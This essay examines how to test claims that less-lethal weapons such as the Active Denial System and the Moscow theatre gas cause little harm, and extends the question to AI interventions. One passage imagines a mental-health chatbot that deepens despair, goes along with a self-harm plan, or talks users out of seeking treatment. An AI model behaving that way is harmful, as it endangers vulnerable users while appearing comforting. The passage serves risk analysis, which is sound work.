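# Testing claims of low harm before release: less-lethal weapons and AI interventions

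## What a claim of low harm says

The Active Denial System is a weapon the US military developed to drive people away without killing them. It heats the outermost layer of their skin with a beam of millimetre waves (a kind of microwave). Its developers say the heat becomes unbearable within seconds. According to *A Narrative Summary and Independent Assessment of the Active Denial System* (Kenny, Ziskin and colleagues, 2008), the sensation stops when the person moves out of the beam.

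Makers of rubber bullets, tear gas and stun grenades say their products cause brief pain and rarely injure. An army or a police force has to decide whether to believe such a claim before it puts the weapon into use, when nobody has yet seen it fired at a real crowd. Some AI products are also released to the public with a promise of low risk before anyone has watched large numbers of people use them. What evidence should be enough to accept these claims, and does the standard that suits a heat-beam weapon also suit a chatbot?

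### Weapons that may still kill

A less-lethal weapon is meant to stop or repel people with a low chance of death or lasting injury. The name of the category has changed several times. *Brief History of the Evolutions of Counter-Personnel Non-Lethal Weapons* (Metz, 2021) quotes a 1972 report to the US National Science Foundation that treated "non-lethal" as a relative term. The report expected regular use of any such weapon to cause some deaths, because people's bodies differ, devices malfunction and users mishandle them. In 1986 a conference of police, military and scientific experts chose "less-than-lethal" instead, because any of these weapons could kill if misused. The US military has kept "non-lethal".

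The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) defines non-lethal weapons as those explicitly designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately, while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Their effects should be reversible. Because the definition is based on design and intent, a weapon that killed someone every year could still meet it if its designers had tried to keep deaths few. The Department's policy, stated in *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), is that these weapons need not have "a zero probability" of causing death or permanent injury.

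The policy seems unavoidable. The National Academies' *Discussion of Health Effects of Non-Lethal Weapons* describes the designer's dilemma: to have any effect, a weapon often has to put a lot of energy into a body or change its chemistry, yet stay well short of permanent damage. A device with no chance of injuring anyone would probably not stop anyone either. But once the policy allows some risk, a buyer cannot tell from the label "non-lethal" how large that risk is.

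### Sorting injuries by the care they need

The Department's 2012 instruction defines reversibility as the ability to return a person to the functioning they had before the weapon hit them, usually measured by the time and effort recovery takes. It defines a permanent injury as physical damage that permanently impairs the body's function and restricts the person's work or other activities for life.

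That second definition is narrower than the everyday meaning because both parts of it must hold. It excludes a scar that restricts nothing, and it excludes lasting fear, which is not physical damage. King, Finnin and Kramer (2019) point out in *Significance of Open Wounds Potentially Caused by Non-Lethal Weapons* that scars can bring pain, itching, stiffness and emotional distress, and that there is no objective measure of how a scar affects someone's quality of life. Their study comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

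Developers have to report the risk of significant injury, which is the chance that a weapon directly causes death, a permanent injury, or an injury that needs more than self-aid or buddy aid (help from a comrade). The Department classifies the care an injury needs with a three-level "health care capability index". Index 0 covers injuries that the injured person, a comrade or a soldier with basic lifesaving skills can deal with. Index 1 covers injuries that need care from a first responder, such as resuscitation, stabilisation or emergency treatment. Index 2 covers injuries that need a hospital with surgery and advanced emergency care. An injury at index 1 or 2 counts as significant.

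Here is how three injuries fall under those definitions. The blister and the burn come from trials of the Active Denial System that Kenny and colleagues reviewed, and the open wound comes from the study by King and colleagues.

| Injury | Care | Index | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few small blisters on the ankle | None; they healed within days | 0 | No |
| An open wound deeper than the dermis, the skin's inner layer | Emergency treatment or more | 1 or higher | Yes |
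| Second-degree burns on both legs | A burn centre removed dead tissue and applied temporary pigskin grafts | 2 | Yes |

Injuries with the same medical name can fall at different levels. *Non-Lethal Weapons Human Effects* (Simonds, 2014), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, works through the example of a stun grenade, using illustrative figures rather than measurements of a real device. Every first-degree burn stays at index 0, while 57% of second-degree burns need only basic aid and 43% count as significant. All permanent hearing loss counts as significant whatever care it needs, presumably because it is permanent.

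The risk itself is a product of two probabilities:

Risk of significant injury = P(injury occurs) × P(injury is significant, given that it occurs)

Suppose a weapon hits 1,000 people, injures 250 of them, and 85 of those injuries are significant. The first probability is 25%, the second is 34%, and the risk of significant injury is 8.5%. When a weapon can injure in several ways, Simonds multiplies together the chances of escaping each significant injury and subtracts the result from one. The sample stun grenade comes out at 28%. (This treats the injuries as independent of one another, which is doubtful for a grenade that goes off too close to someone.)

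Analysts get the second probability in different ways. Simonds's slides take it from a survey of medical experts; in the stun grenade example, 60% of multiple rib fractures are significant. *Significance of Rib Fractures from Blunt-Impact Non-Lethal Weapons* (King, Cazares and colleagues, 2018) instead divides fractures into types and gives each type a one or a zero, depending on the care it requires and whether it is likely to leave permanent damage. This approach is easier to check because a reader can see which feature of an injury determined its value.

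### Five parts of a claim

Nobody can test the claim "It causes only brief pain" without first settling which harm it refers to, how severe that harm is, how long it lasts, how often it happens, and under what conditions of use.

A claim of low harm may cover only some kinds of harm. A claim about burns, for example, does not cover the beam's effects on eyes. The official measure also counts only injuries that the weapon directly causes, so on a strict reading it excludes a broken ankle that someone suffers while running from the beam.

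Whether an injury counts as significant depends on a threshold that people can change. When King, Finnin and Kramer wrote in 2019, the military's Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate classed every skin penetration by a projectile as significant. They recommended classing superficial wounds as not significant if they heal without infection and are away from vulnerable places such as the face or a joint. That may well be medically right, but it means that a weapon's risk of significant injury can fall without any change to the weapon or the wounds it makes. Two risk figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold.

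Words like "temporary" and "reversible" are just as vague about duration, and the Department's definition sets no time limit. The beam's heat ends in seconds and a small blister heals in days, but an injury that keeps someone off work for six months is also reversible if they then recover fully.

The rate of a harm depends on whether injuries are counted per shot or per exposure. An exposure is one occasion on which the effect reaches one person, so a single shot of a wide beam can produce many exposures. At one demonstration of the Active Denial System in 2005, according to Kenny and colleagues, 65 shots produced 914 exposures, and two people got blisters. That is one person blistered per 457 exposures, or roughly one per 33 shots. A commander predicting injuries from an evening's use needs the rate per shot, while a person in the crowd cares more about the rate per exposure.

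The rate also applies to a particular group of people, so a rate measured in fit young soldiers may not hold for other groups. Rush (2018), in *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions*, stresses that the risk of significant injury is an estimate for a group, not for any individual in it, and that whoever writes the requirement should specify the group.

A claim of low harm also depends on the conditions of use. Simonds defines the risk of significant injury as the probability of such an injury when the weapon is "used as intended", and Rush adds the same qualification. The Department's 2012 definition does not contain it. The qualification matters because it excludes injuries caused by a wrong setting or a shot at too short a range from the stated risk. The National Academies give the example of a blunt round with a design range of 50 metres. At that distance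 it causes enough temporary pain to make someone stop. At 25 metres the same round may injure permanently, and the person it hits may be a bystander standing closer than the target. When Kenny and colleagues ask whether the beam's energy is safe as well as effective, they answer "yes, under certain conditions".

A claim with all five parts might read, "Among healthy adults, at approved distances and power settings, fewer than one exposure in a thousand causes a burn that needs more than self-aid or buddy aid, or that has not healed within a month." This is clumsier than "causes only brief pain", but an experiment could in principle prove it false.

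### Claims that are easy to confuse

In January 2007 a military news story, DVIDS's *DoD Shows Off Non-lethal Energy Weapon* (2007), repeated the Defense Department's statement that the Active Denial System repels people instantly "without causing injury". About ten weeks later the beam burned a volunteer airman badly enough to put him in a burn centre for two days. The statement was a fair description of what usually happens, since even small blisters appeared in fewer than one exposure in a thousand across the trials, but it was wrong as a claim that the beam never causes injury.

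"Causes only transient harm" has the same two readings. Suppose a weapon hits 100,000 people, of whom 99,990 recover within a minute and ten lose the sight of an eye. The harm is transient in 99.99% of cases, and someone who examined a few hundred of these people at random would almost certainly report that the weapon does no lasting damage. A maker who wants to claim the second reading needs evidence about the rare cases, because no amount of evidence about typical cases can support it.

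Low harm is also different from less harm than the alternative. Metz quotes a 1972 comparative definition, under which non-lethal means "substantially less lethal" than something like a firearm. The risk of significant injury is an absolute number, so it can be high even for a weapon that meets that definition. In one of Simonds's illustrations, the risk of significant injury must be no more than 15%, and a system passes at 14%. That is about one significant injury for every seven people, which would be a great improvement on rifle fire, but few people would call it low. Conversely, a weapon with a tiny risk still adds harm if the officers who carry it would otherwise have talked to the crowd, so the comparison depends on what they would have done without it.

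"We found no harm" is a much weaker statement than "we showed that harm is rare". If a weapon seriously injures one person in every thousand, a trial on 100 people will find no serious injuries about nine times out of ten. The same result in a trial on 100,000 people would be much stronger evidence that serious injuries are rare. Researchers could truthfully report "no serious injuries" after either trial, so the statement is useless without the number of exposures.

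### What harm means for an AI intervention

An AI intervention is an AI system or feature used on or for people, such as an AI that prescribes medicine. This AI does harm when it prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to, misses a dangerous combination of drugs, sets the wrong dose, or dismisses a rash that is the first sign of something serious. Each prescription is one exposure. The injuries are mostly physical, so the three levels of care apply with little difficulty: a mild rash needs no treatment, a severe allergic reaction needs emergency care, and some errors put people in hospital.

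Readers are likely to confuse errors with harms. "The AI prescribes correctly 99% of the time" is a claim about errors. Many wrong prescriptions do no damage, and a prescription that any doctor would have approved can still cause a bad reaction. A low error rate is good, but a claim of low harm also requires knowing what happened to the patients.

A mental-health chatbot is a harder case. It could deepen someone's despair, go along with a plan for self-harm, or be just comforting enough that a person who needs treatment never seeks it. The natural unit of exposure is one conversation, but the damage may build up over fifty conversations, none of which looks bad by itself. Nothing like the pain of the beam makes the user leave, and the user may even enjoy a conversation that does harm.

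Most of this lies outside the military's definitions. A permanent injury requires physical damage, and a significant injury must be fatal, be permanent, or need care from at least a first responder. A user who stayed depressed for years because a chatbot talked them out of seeing a doctor would not count toward the chatbot's risk of significant injury. Its maker could accurately report a risk close to zero. Anyone who wants to hold the chatbot to the same standard as the heat beam therefore first has to write a new list of harms and decide how severe each must be to count.

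## The margin between pain and injury: the Active Denial System

The safety case for the Active Denial System rests on the gap between the skin temperature at which people leave the beam and the temperature at which they burn. Kenny and colleagues report that people leave when their skin gets slightly hotter than 43–44 °C. First-degree burns begin at about 51 °C and second-degree burns at about 58 °C. If everyone left at that point, the weapon would hurt people without injuring them. The protection this gap gives depends on how fast skin heats and whether people leave in time.

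### How the beam heats skin

The beam has a frequency of 95 gigahertz and a wavelength of about 3.2 mm. Skin is mostly water, which absorbs such waves strongly. Only 13.5% of the beam's power is left at a depth of 0.4 mm, according to *Limited Military Utility Assessment of the Active Denial System (ADS)* (Scholl, Blick and colleagues, 2003), the plan for one of the main field tests. The beam therefore doesn't heat internal organs directly. Air absorbs only about 10% of the power over a kilometre in moderately humid weather. Altmann (2008), who independently analysed the weapon's physics, thinks this is probably part of why the designers chose the frequency.

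How fast the skin heats depends on the beam's power density, in watts per square centimetre. The US military keeps this number secret. Altmann estimated a maximum of about 8 W/cm² from a 2006 test plan, which capped the energy of a single exposure at 12 joules per square centimetre. If the longest setting, six seconds, went with the lowest setting, a quarter of full power, then a quarter of full power is 2 W/cm² and full power is 8. (He also checks this against the occupational exposure limit, but the check contains an arithmetic slip: 20 times 40 milliwatts is 0.8 watts, not 8. The figure is a plausible estimate and no more.)

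The simplest model treats skin as a thick, uniform slab that a constant beam heats at the surface. Heat soaks inward as it arrives, so the warm layer thickens and each further degree takes longer than the one before:

temperature rise = constant × power density × √time

Unheated skin is at about 34 °C. It must warm by 10 degrees to reach 44 °C, and by 24 degrees to reach 58 °C, where second-degree burns begin. At a fixed power, the 24-degree rise takes (24 ÷ 10)² ≈ 5.8 times as long as the 10-degree rise, so if the beam becomes unbearable after one second, a second-degree burn begins after nearly six.

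The margin in power is much smaller than the margin in time. The temperature rise is proportional to power, so for a shot of fixed length, 2.4 times the power turns a 10-degree rise into a 24-degree one.

The model assumes that skin absorbs all the energy at its surface, that blood carries no heat away, that the power stays constant and that the person stands still. Walters, Blick and colleagues made the measurements that come closest to testing it in *Heating and pain sensation produced in human skin by millimeter waves* (2000). They exposed 10 people to 94 GHz waves, a nearly identical frequency, for three seconds at a time and recorded skin temperature with infrared cameras. Pricking pain began at 43.9 °C on average, 9.9 degrees above the resting temperature. The heating agreed well with their own thermal model, but that model, unlike the one above, accounted for how deeply the waves penetrate.

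A model of skin heating can ignore blood flow for a few seconds, and the weapon's shots last between one and six seconds. Nelson, Walters and colleagues (2003), in *Inter-species extrapolation of skin heating resulting from millimeter wave irradiation*, found that heating from strong, brief exposures closely followed a conduction model with negligible blood flow. Blood flow matters in long, weak exposures, where Walters, Ryan and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of blood flow on skin heating induced by millimeter wave irradiation*, found that skin with twice the normal blood flow heated much more slowly.

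The heat arrives throughout the outer few tenths of a millimetre of skin, not all at the surface as the square-root rule assumes. The temperature therefore climbs almost in proportion to time at first, and the square-root slowdown begins only once heat has spread well beyond that layer. In Altmann's model, which includes this effect, skin exposed to 2 W/cm² gained 10 degrees in 1.8 seconds and 20 degrees, roughly where he puts the onset of burns, in 5.3 seconds. At 8 W/cm² the times were 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. The ratio between the two times is therefore between 2.3 and 2.9, whereas the square-root rule gives 4. The factor of 5.8 is too large for the same reason. At full power a person would have about 0.4 seconds between first pain and the start of injury, and the shortest shot the operator could select was one second.

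A single "burn temperature" is also a simplification, because burns depend on time as well as heat, and this one makes the beam look more dangerous than it is. Altmann cites older experiments in which skin suffered severe burns after two hours at 45 °C, 15 minutes at 48 °C or five seconds at 60 °C. Skin that reaches 58 °C for an instant and then cools may suffer less than a second-degree burn.

According to *Effects of Exposure to 400-W, 95-GHz Millimeter Wave Energy* (Cook, 2006), an Air Force plan for tests on moving people, pain increases until the skin reaches 55–60 °C and then stops increasing, although further heating can still injure. Someone still in the beam at that point gets no additional pain to warn them that the harm is getting worse.

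### Animals, eyes and small patches of skin

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory first damaged rat and pig skin with millimetre waves to find how much energy causes burns, and compared the results with a 1947 study of skin burned by ordinary heat. They concluded that making a person flee took much less energy than burning the animals. Another group exposed animals to 1 W/cm² for ten seconds and found no sign that it promoted cancer.

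Eyes needed separate tests because the cornea has no skin over it. According to Scholl and colleagues, temporary damage to the cornea begins at 5–6 J/cm² and heals within 24 hours, while monkeys and people blink at about 1 J/cm², in less than a quarter of a second. Even at Altmann's maximum of 8 W/cm², a quarter of a second delivers only 2 J/cm², so someone who blinks on time should be safe. Kenny and colleagues plot detection, blinking, temporary damage and permanent damage on one graph and find no overlap. However, the data on permanent damage come from rabbits, those on temporary damage from monkeys, and those on blinking from monkeys and people.

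Altmann is sceptical that blinking protects the eye. For several years the test plans cited a study of the blink reflex as "in preparation", and it still had not appeared when he searched in January 2008. Later plans gave the study a title that mentions only monkeys. He adds that the blink reflex against bright visible lasers fails in about 80% of people, though he says it is unclear whether the cornea's reflex to heat also fails. Closing the eye also exposes the eyelid to the beam, and Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Impacts of Crowd-Control Weapons* says eyelid skin is only 0.2 mm deep.

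The researchers also checked contact lenses, spectacles, binoculars and night-vision goggles, and found that none of them made the beam more dangerous to the eye. Laser eye surgery made eyes more vulnerable only in long exposures. In a six-second exposure, irreversible damage began at 26.5 J/cm² in treated eyes and at 31 J/cm² in untreated eyes. The researchers thought an open eye was unlikely to be exposed for that long.

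Early tests of whether people would flee, which involved 60 people, also used small areas of skin because the available transmitters were too weak to cover more. The researchers then built a device that could cover much of the body and tested it on the backs of 72 people. Comparing the two experiments, Cook reports that a larger exposed area lowered both the median effective dose (the dose at which half of people flee) and the skin temperature at which people escaped. A wide beam is therefore safer for the same effect, presumably because it excites more nerve endings at once.

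### Whole bodies and field exercises

The researchers exposed people's backs first because they had not finished the eye studies. When they moved on to the front, they began with partly clothed volunteers, whose skin temperature they could record. They started with low powers, told the volunteers what those were, and raised the power until they found the lowest level that worked. Later volunteers were fully clothed and did not know what power to expect.

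In September 2003 the military held its first large exercise with realistic scenarios, at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Scholl and colleagues planned it cautiously. No shot was to heat skin above 50 °C, just below the threshold for a first-degree burn. Volunteers could not wear glasses or contact lenses, and people who had had eye surgery or had vulnerable skin could not take part. The field had at least two barriers to hide behind. Anyone who felt intense pain had to stop, raise a hand and count to 15 while their skin cooled, and the operator could not fire at them until they had finished.

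The operators fired 636 shots at 35 volunteers, and the medical monitor described every reaction as minor. Fifteen people had pain, tenderness, tingling or warmth for between 15 minutes and about three hours. Five had symptoms for more than 24 hours: pain, redness around the eye, conjunctivitis and, in one case, tiny blisters on an eyelid. All five recovered. But nearly all the lasting symptoms Kenny and colleagues list are in or near the eye, where the evidence for a margin relied most heavily on animal tests and an unpublished study.

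The limits later became looser. The 2006 plan that Altmann used allowed skin to reach up to 60 °C briefly, which is above the 58 °C threshold for second-degree burns.

Between the two plans, the military demonstrated a vehicle-mounted version of the weapon at three sites. Kenny and colleagues give these results:

| Site and date | Scenario | Shots | Exposures | Blisters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
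| Creech Air Force Base, Nevada, August 2005 | Perimeter and urban | 65 | 914 | Small ankle blisters on two people |
| Fort Benning, Georgia, September 2005 | Urban | 979 | 1,462 | One on a shin |
| Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, April 2006 | Maritime | 305 | 474 | One on a gum, visible only under magnification |

None of the blisters needed treatment, and all healed within a few days. The exposures add up to 2,850, yet Kenny and colleagues write that the demonstrations involved "over 3,500 exposures", and they do not explain where the other 650 or more took place. Four blistered people in 2,850 exposures is an injury rate of about one in 710, and four in 3,500 is one in 875. Both are higher than the rate of less than one in a thousand that they state elsewhere, which is possible only if they also counted exposures from other trials.

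### Reflections, range and cold skin

People in the same beam can receive very different amounts of power, because ground, water, vehicles and walls reflect millimetre waves, and a reflection can add to the direct beam. In theory, this can multiply the heating by two to four. Researchers measured a smaller effect in 2003 by exposing volunteers' backs at constant power, with and without a reflection off the ground. Peak skin temperature rose by 7.4 degrees without the reflection and by 10.9 degrees with it, a 47% larger increase.

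The volunteers also reacted faster to the reflected beam. The researchers concluded that this made up for the extra power and left the safety margin essentially unchanged. The square-root model supports this only in part. Raising the power by 47% shortens the time to pain and the time to a burn by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. But both times, and the number of seconds between them, fall to less than half of what they were, and a person's reaction time doesn't shrink in proportion.

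Reflections caused injuries in tests of the Silent Guardian, a smaller Raytheon version of the weapon whose beam has about a third of the area. Parker, Nelson and colleagues (2017) report three blisters in *Thermal and Behavioral Effects of Exposure to 30-kW, 95-GHz Millimeter Wave Energy*. Two were less than 5 mm across, one in a navel and one just above the fold of the buttocks. The third was 3 cm long and took two weeks to heal. It formed on the inner arm of a man aiming a mock rifle, which had reflected the beam onto his arm. The researchers halted the study, moved the target to the other side of the beam so that the shooter's body would shield his arm, and lowered the power.

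By one estimate, reflections usually add 10–50% to an exposure and can double it. No dose setting on the weapon can fully allow for this, because the operator can't see the reflections. Before field tests of the Active Denial System, the researchers mapped the site with panels of carbon-loaded Teflon, which heat up about as fast as skin. A patrol that stops in an unfamiliar street is unlikely to map it first.

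The beam's intensity also varies with distance. It peaks at a certain distance from the antenna, called the Fresnel maximum, and the beam spreads out beyond that point. In early 2001 researchers found that the peak was too strong in the first prototype and refocused its antenna. The airman who was badly burned in 2007 was standing at or near this distance. The problem is worse for the Silent Guardian. Parker and colleagues calculate that if someone ran towards it from 250 metres away at six metres a second, the power density reaching them would rise from 3.03 to 5.0 W/cm² within ten seconds. At the higher level, a three-second shot delivers 15 J/cm², which is over the safety limit of 12 J/cm², so the operator would have to keep measuring the distance and turning the power down to stay within the limit.

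The developers' model of skin heating used temperature measurements from Kirtland, which is warm and dry, and the panel that reviewed the research doubted that it would apply in cold or humid places. "It has little generality," said Robert Adair, a physicist on the panel. The square-root rule shows why cold could matter. Suppose that a person's skin starts at 28 °C instead of 34 °C and that pain and burns still begin at 44 °C and 58 °C. The skin then has to warm by 16 degrees for pain and 30 degrees for a burn, so the burn takes only (30 ÷ 16)² ≈ 3.5 times as long as the pain. An operator who sees the beam working slowly may also turn up the power, which further cuts the time left before a burn.

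The laboratory tested the effect of weather on pain, but only in air between 28 and 34 °C. Pain thresholds did not vary with temperature or humidity within that range. The tests did not establish whether thresholds are different in cold weather.

### Why people left sooner in the field

Reflections, changing distances and cold weather make the effect of a shot harder to predict in the field than in the laboratory. Yet the researchers reported a wider safety margin in the field, where volunteers fled at a skin temperature about 10 degrees lower than in the laboratory.

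Given this 10-degree difference, 44 °C cannot be the temperature at which laboratory volunteers fled, because field volunteers would then have fled at 34 °C, the temperature of unheated skin. If 44 °C is the field figure, people in the laboratory stayed until about 54 °C, past the threshold for a first-degree burn. Walters, Blick and colleagues did find that pain begins at 44 °C in the laboratory, but people can tolerate some pain before they flee. According to Cook, how much they tolerate also depends on how long the pain lasts, how much skin it covers, and their motivation and experience.

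The difference arises partly because the larger beam makes people flee at a lower temperature, and partly because field volunteers were free to move and had little reason to stay. Laboratory volunteers typically held still and tested their own tolerance. Kenny and colleagues quote a researcher who infers from the difference that the laboratory margins are "conservative". That holds for people like the field volunteers, but someone with a strong reason to stay, or no way out, is closer to the laboratory case.

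Parker and colleagues tested people who did have a reason to stay. Nineteen volunteers had to carry a mock roadside bomb across a 20-metre course, arm it and bury it while an operator fired the Silent Guardian at them in three-second shots. The power was well below the level that repels 90% of people. The beam slowed them by an average of 24 seconds, but they still succeeded in 28 of 38 trials, compared with 32 of 38 without the beam. In another task, shooters who could duck behind a low barrier were off target 41% of the time under the beam and almost never without it. These people came back after each shot, each time exposing skin that might not have cooled. Some of them might well have been burned if the power had been higher and there had been no enforced two-second pause between shots.

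The same researchers say it is unclear how people will behave when they can no longer limit their own exposure, for instance because an automatic tracker keeps the beam on them. They recommend finding out before anyone builds such a tracker.

### Why a gap between averages is not enough

People differ in the dose that works on them and the dose that harms them, so a careful definition of a safety margin uses two dose-response curves. One shows the share of people who respond as intended at each dose, and the other shows the share who are injured. Both rise from zero towards 100%. Pharmacologists often summarise the distance between the curves by dividing the dose that harms half of people by the dose that works on half.

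This ratio compares the midpoints of the two curves, but a beam that repelled only half a crowd would be a failure. The user instead picks a dose high on the effect curve, where nearly everyone responds. Injuries at that dose come from the low end of the injury curve, among the people who are easiest to hurt. Two weapons with the same ratio can therefore injure very different numbers of people if their curves have different slopes.

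Parker and colleagues report part of the beam's effect curve. They began at a power that they expected to repel 50–70% of people within three seconds and raised it in small steps until it repelled 90%. That took 9.1 J/cm² with the Silent Guardian, and they give 6.6 J/cm² as the equivalent for the Active Denial System, which has a wider beam. They put the threshold for a second-degree burn at 20–30 J/cm², about two to three times the dose for the narrower beam and three to four and a half times the dose for the wider one. A reflection that doubled the dose would expose someone in the narrower beam to 18.2 J/cm², almost at the lower end of the burn threshold, and someone in the wider beam to 13.2 J/cm².

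These numbers are less reliable than they look. Only 13 people, all men, finished the experiment, so the 90% criterion allowed at most one of them to stay in the beam. The result is therefore little evidence of how the most tolerant 1% of a crowd would react. Energy per square centimetre is also an imperfect measure of dose, since the same energy heats skin more when it arrives faster. In Altmann's model, 8 J/cm² brings skin to 60 °C if it arrives in one second and to 51 °C if it takes four. A threshold of 20–30 J/cm² also doesn't show how the risk of injury changes with dose. The two small blisters in this experiment followed exposures of no more than 6.9 and 9.1 J/cm², far below that threshold, probably because folds and hollows of the body concentrated the beam.

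Nobody can ethically measure the upper part of the injury curve in people, so researchers rely on animals and models. *Thermal damage to the skin from 8.2 and 95 GHz microwave exposures* (2024) reports burn experiments on pigs. In *Active Denial Technology Computational Human Effects End-To-End Hypermodel* (2021), Cazares, Snyder and colleagues modelled the process from the antenna to the person's decision to flee. They hoped to use the model to weigh the chance of repelling someone against the risk of significant injury. They had data to validate only the first stage, the power that reaches the target, so the stages for skin heating, pain and behaviour remained unvalidated. The outcome was also sensitive to the density of pain receptors in a person's skin, and they say the natural variation in this density is not well understood.

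### The gas in the Moscow theatre

Knockout gas shows how badly a large ratio between the medians can mislead. In October 2002 Russian forces used a gas, reportedly a derivative of the opioid anaesthetic fentanyl, to incapacitate Chechen militants holding about 750 hostages in a Moscow theatre. At least 127 hostages died, nearly 17%, according to the magazine Arms Control Today.

Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003), in *Beware the Siren’s Song*, asked whether this was bad luck or what one should expect. They assumed that a drug knocks people out by binding to one kind of receptor in the body and kills by binding to another, and that the share of people affected matches the share of receptors bound. This gives two curves of the same shape:

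share incapacitated = 1 ÷ (1 + ED50 ÷ dose)

share killed = 1 ÷ (1 + LD50 ÷ dose)

ED50 is the dose that incapacitates half of people, and LD50 is the dose that kills half. The example uses an imaginary drug with an ED50 of 1 unit and an LD50 of 1,000 units, a ratio that pharmacologists would consider exceptionally safe. To stop gunmen from shooting or setting off explosives, a rescuer wants to incapacitate about 99% of the people in the room. The formula for incapacitation gives a required dose of 99 units, and the formula for deaths shows that this dose kills 9% of them.

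A US military standard for such chemicals was to incapacitate 98% of people and kill fewer than 0.5%. In the model, meeting that standard requires a ratio of about 10,000. Known sedatives and anaesthetics have ratios of about 5 to 10, and rarely more than 20.

Animal data can make a drug's safety margin look wider than it is in humans. Sufentanil, a relative of fentanyl, has a safety ratio of 25,000 as a painkiller in rats. In humans, full anaesthesia takes a concentration of about 5 nanograms per kilogram, but breathing is at risk above 0.4. Klotz and colleagues conclude that sufentanil's ratio for incapacitating people is barely more than 1.

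They think their model makes the gas look safer than it would be in use. A real attacker has to use more than the model's dose to make the gas act quickly, and he will err towards too much because using too little could get his own side killed. The gas spreads unevenly. People who have passed out go on breathing it, which could take them to ten times the planned dose or more. The hostages include children, old people and the sick, whereas the gunmen are likely to be young, fit and harder to knock out.

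The deaths in Moscow do not confirm the model, although Klotz and colleagues present them as "exactly what happened". In their formulas, a dose that incapacitates 99% of people and kills 17% corresponds to a ratio of about 480. They believe the true ratio for such drugs in humans is tiny. With a ratio of 10, the formulas predict that a dose that incapacitates 99% of people kills 91%. Either the gas incapacitated far fewer than 99% of people, or medical care saved many, or the real curves are steeper than the model's.

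These results depend heavily on the slope of the curves. Making both curves twice as steep means squaring the fractions ED50 ÷ dose and LD50 ÷ dose in the formulas. The imaginary drug with a ratio of 1,000 then kills about one person in 10,000 instead of one in eleven, and meeting the military standard takes a ratio of about 100 instead of 10,000. Klotz and colleagues mention that threshold effects could steepen the curves, but they expect differences between people to flatten them by more.

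Their practical conclusion still holds after this change, since a ratio of 100 is well beyond ordinary anaesthetics. If the curves were four times as steep, a ratio of 10 would just meet the standard in theory, and the case against the gas would have to depend on uneven doses and the hostages' frailty. So the 9% is best read as an illustration, not a forecast. A developer who reports only the ratio between the medians leaves out the steepness of the curves, which can change the expected deaths a thousandfold.

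The beam has one large advantage over the gas that neither curve shows. It is meant to make people leave, and leaving ends the dose, whereas the gas makes people unable to leave, so their dose keeps rising with every breath until someone carries them out.

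## Rare reactions and how many people must be tested

In one field test of the beam, a volunteer wearing a sweater developed hives. Cook calls the reaction physical urticaria (hives triggered by something physical, such as heat, cold or pressure) but does not explain the sweater's role.

Most of the injuries described so far came from too much heat in one place. Hives are different because a susceptible person can react to a dose that has no lasting effect on anyone else. A wide safety margin for ordinary skin doesn't protect that person, and measuring the margin more carefully would not reveal that such people exist. Finding out how many there are requires exposing a lot of people and counting the reactions.

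### The Air Force's injury rate

Cook mentions the hives in a summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory's record up to that point, which covered 35 studies and more than 9,000 exposures, with "an injury rate of 0.04". As a fraction, 0.04 would mean about 360 injuries, but Cook names three: the hives, one person's small blisters, and a second-degree burn from a laboratory mishap. Three injuries in 9,000 exposures is 0.033% and four is 0.044%, so the figure makes sense only as a percentage with its percent sign missing.

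Even then, the stated rate doesn't match the rest of the protocol. In the section on medical risks, Cook writes that six people had blistered in roughly the same 9,000 exposures. Adding the hives case brings the total to at least seven injured people, or nearly 0.08% of exposures, twice the stated rate.

Different definitions of an injury may explain the gap. In Cook's own study, redness that faded within 24 hours, small blisters that healed within 72 hours and eye discomfort that passed within 15 minutes did not count as adverse events. A delayed reaction could also go uncounted. Doctors examined volunteers within 15 minutes of each run and again within ten days of the last run. After that, nobody would contact them unless the study produced new safety information, so volunteers had to report any later symptoms themselves.

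### Who could not take part

Cook recruited active-duty sailors and marines, who are fitter than most crowds, and then screened out anyone with a condition that might make the beam more dangerous or confuse the results. The planners of the 2003 exercise at Kirtland had also turned away people who wore glasses or contact lenses. The 2008 review by Kenny and colleagues reports research on some of these groups:

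| Excluded group | Reason | Later research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wearers of glasses or contact lenses (2003) | Eyewear studies unfinished | No added danger |
| People who had had laser eye surgery | Effects unknown | More vulnerable only in long exposures |
| Pregnant women | Caution; no evidence of harm | No harmful effect on the fetus |
| People with metal implants | No known risk, but they might worry | None reported |
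| People with diabetes | None given | None reported |
| People with glaucoma, very dry eyes or some other eye conditions | Exposure might aggravate them | None reported |
| People with certain skin conditions | Exposure might aggravate them | None reported |

Kenny and colleagues also found no differences in response between age groups. The lack of research on people with implants is probably not serious, since the beam's energy stops in the outer skin. The lack of research on people with diabetes is more serious, because diabetes can numb the feet and legs, and the weapon's safety depends on people feeling pain and leaving.

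It would have been wrong to test a painful weapon first on the people it was most likely to hurt. But results from healthy volunteers don't apply to the groups left out of the tests, however many volunteers are unharmed.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a trial ends without a single serious allergic reaction. Such reactions could still be fairly common, and a short calculation shows how common. If each exposure has the same chance *p* of causing a reaction, and exposures are independent of one another, then

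chance of no reactions in *n* exposures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one reaction more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the solution is simple:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. Doctors use it too. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical paper that urged doctors to report upper bounds for complications that have not yet occurred.

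The Air Force had passed 9,000 exposures when Cook wrote. If it had reached 10,000 without a serious allergic reaction, the upper bound on the rate of such reactions would be 3 in 10,000, or about one in 3,300 exposures. If 600 people had shared those exposures, the upper bound per person would be 3 in 600, or one in 200. At that rate, a crowd of 5,000 would have 25 serious reactions on average. The true rate could be lower, or even zero.

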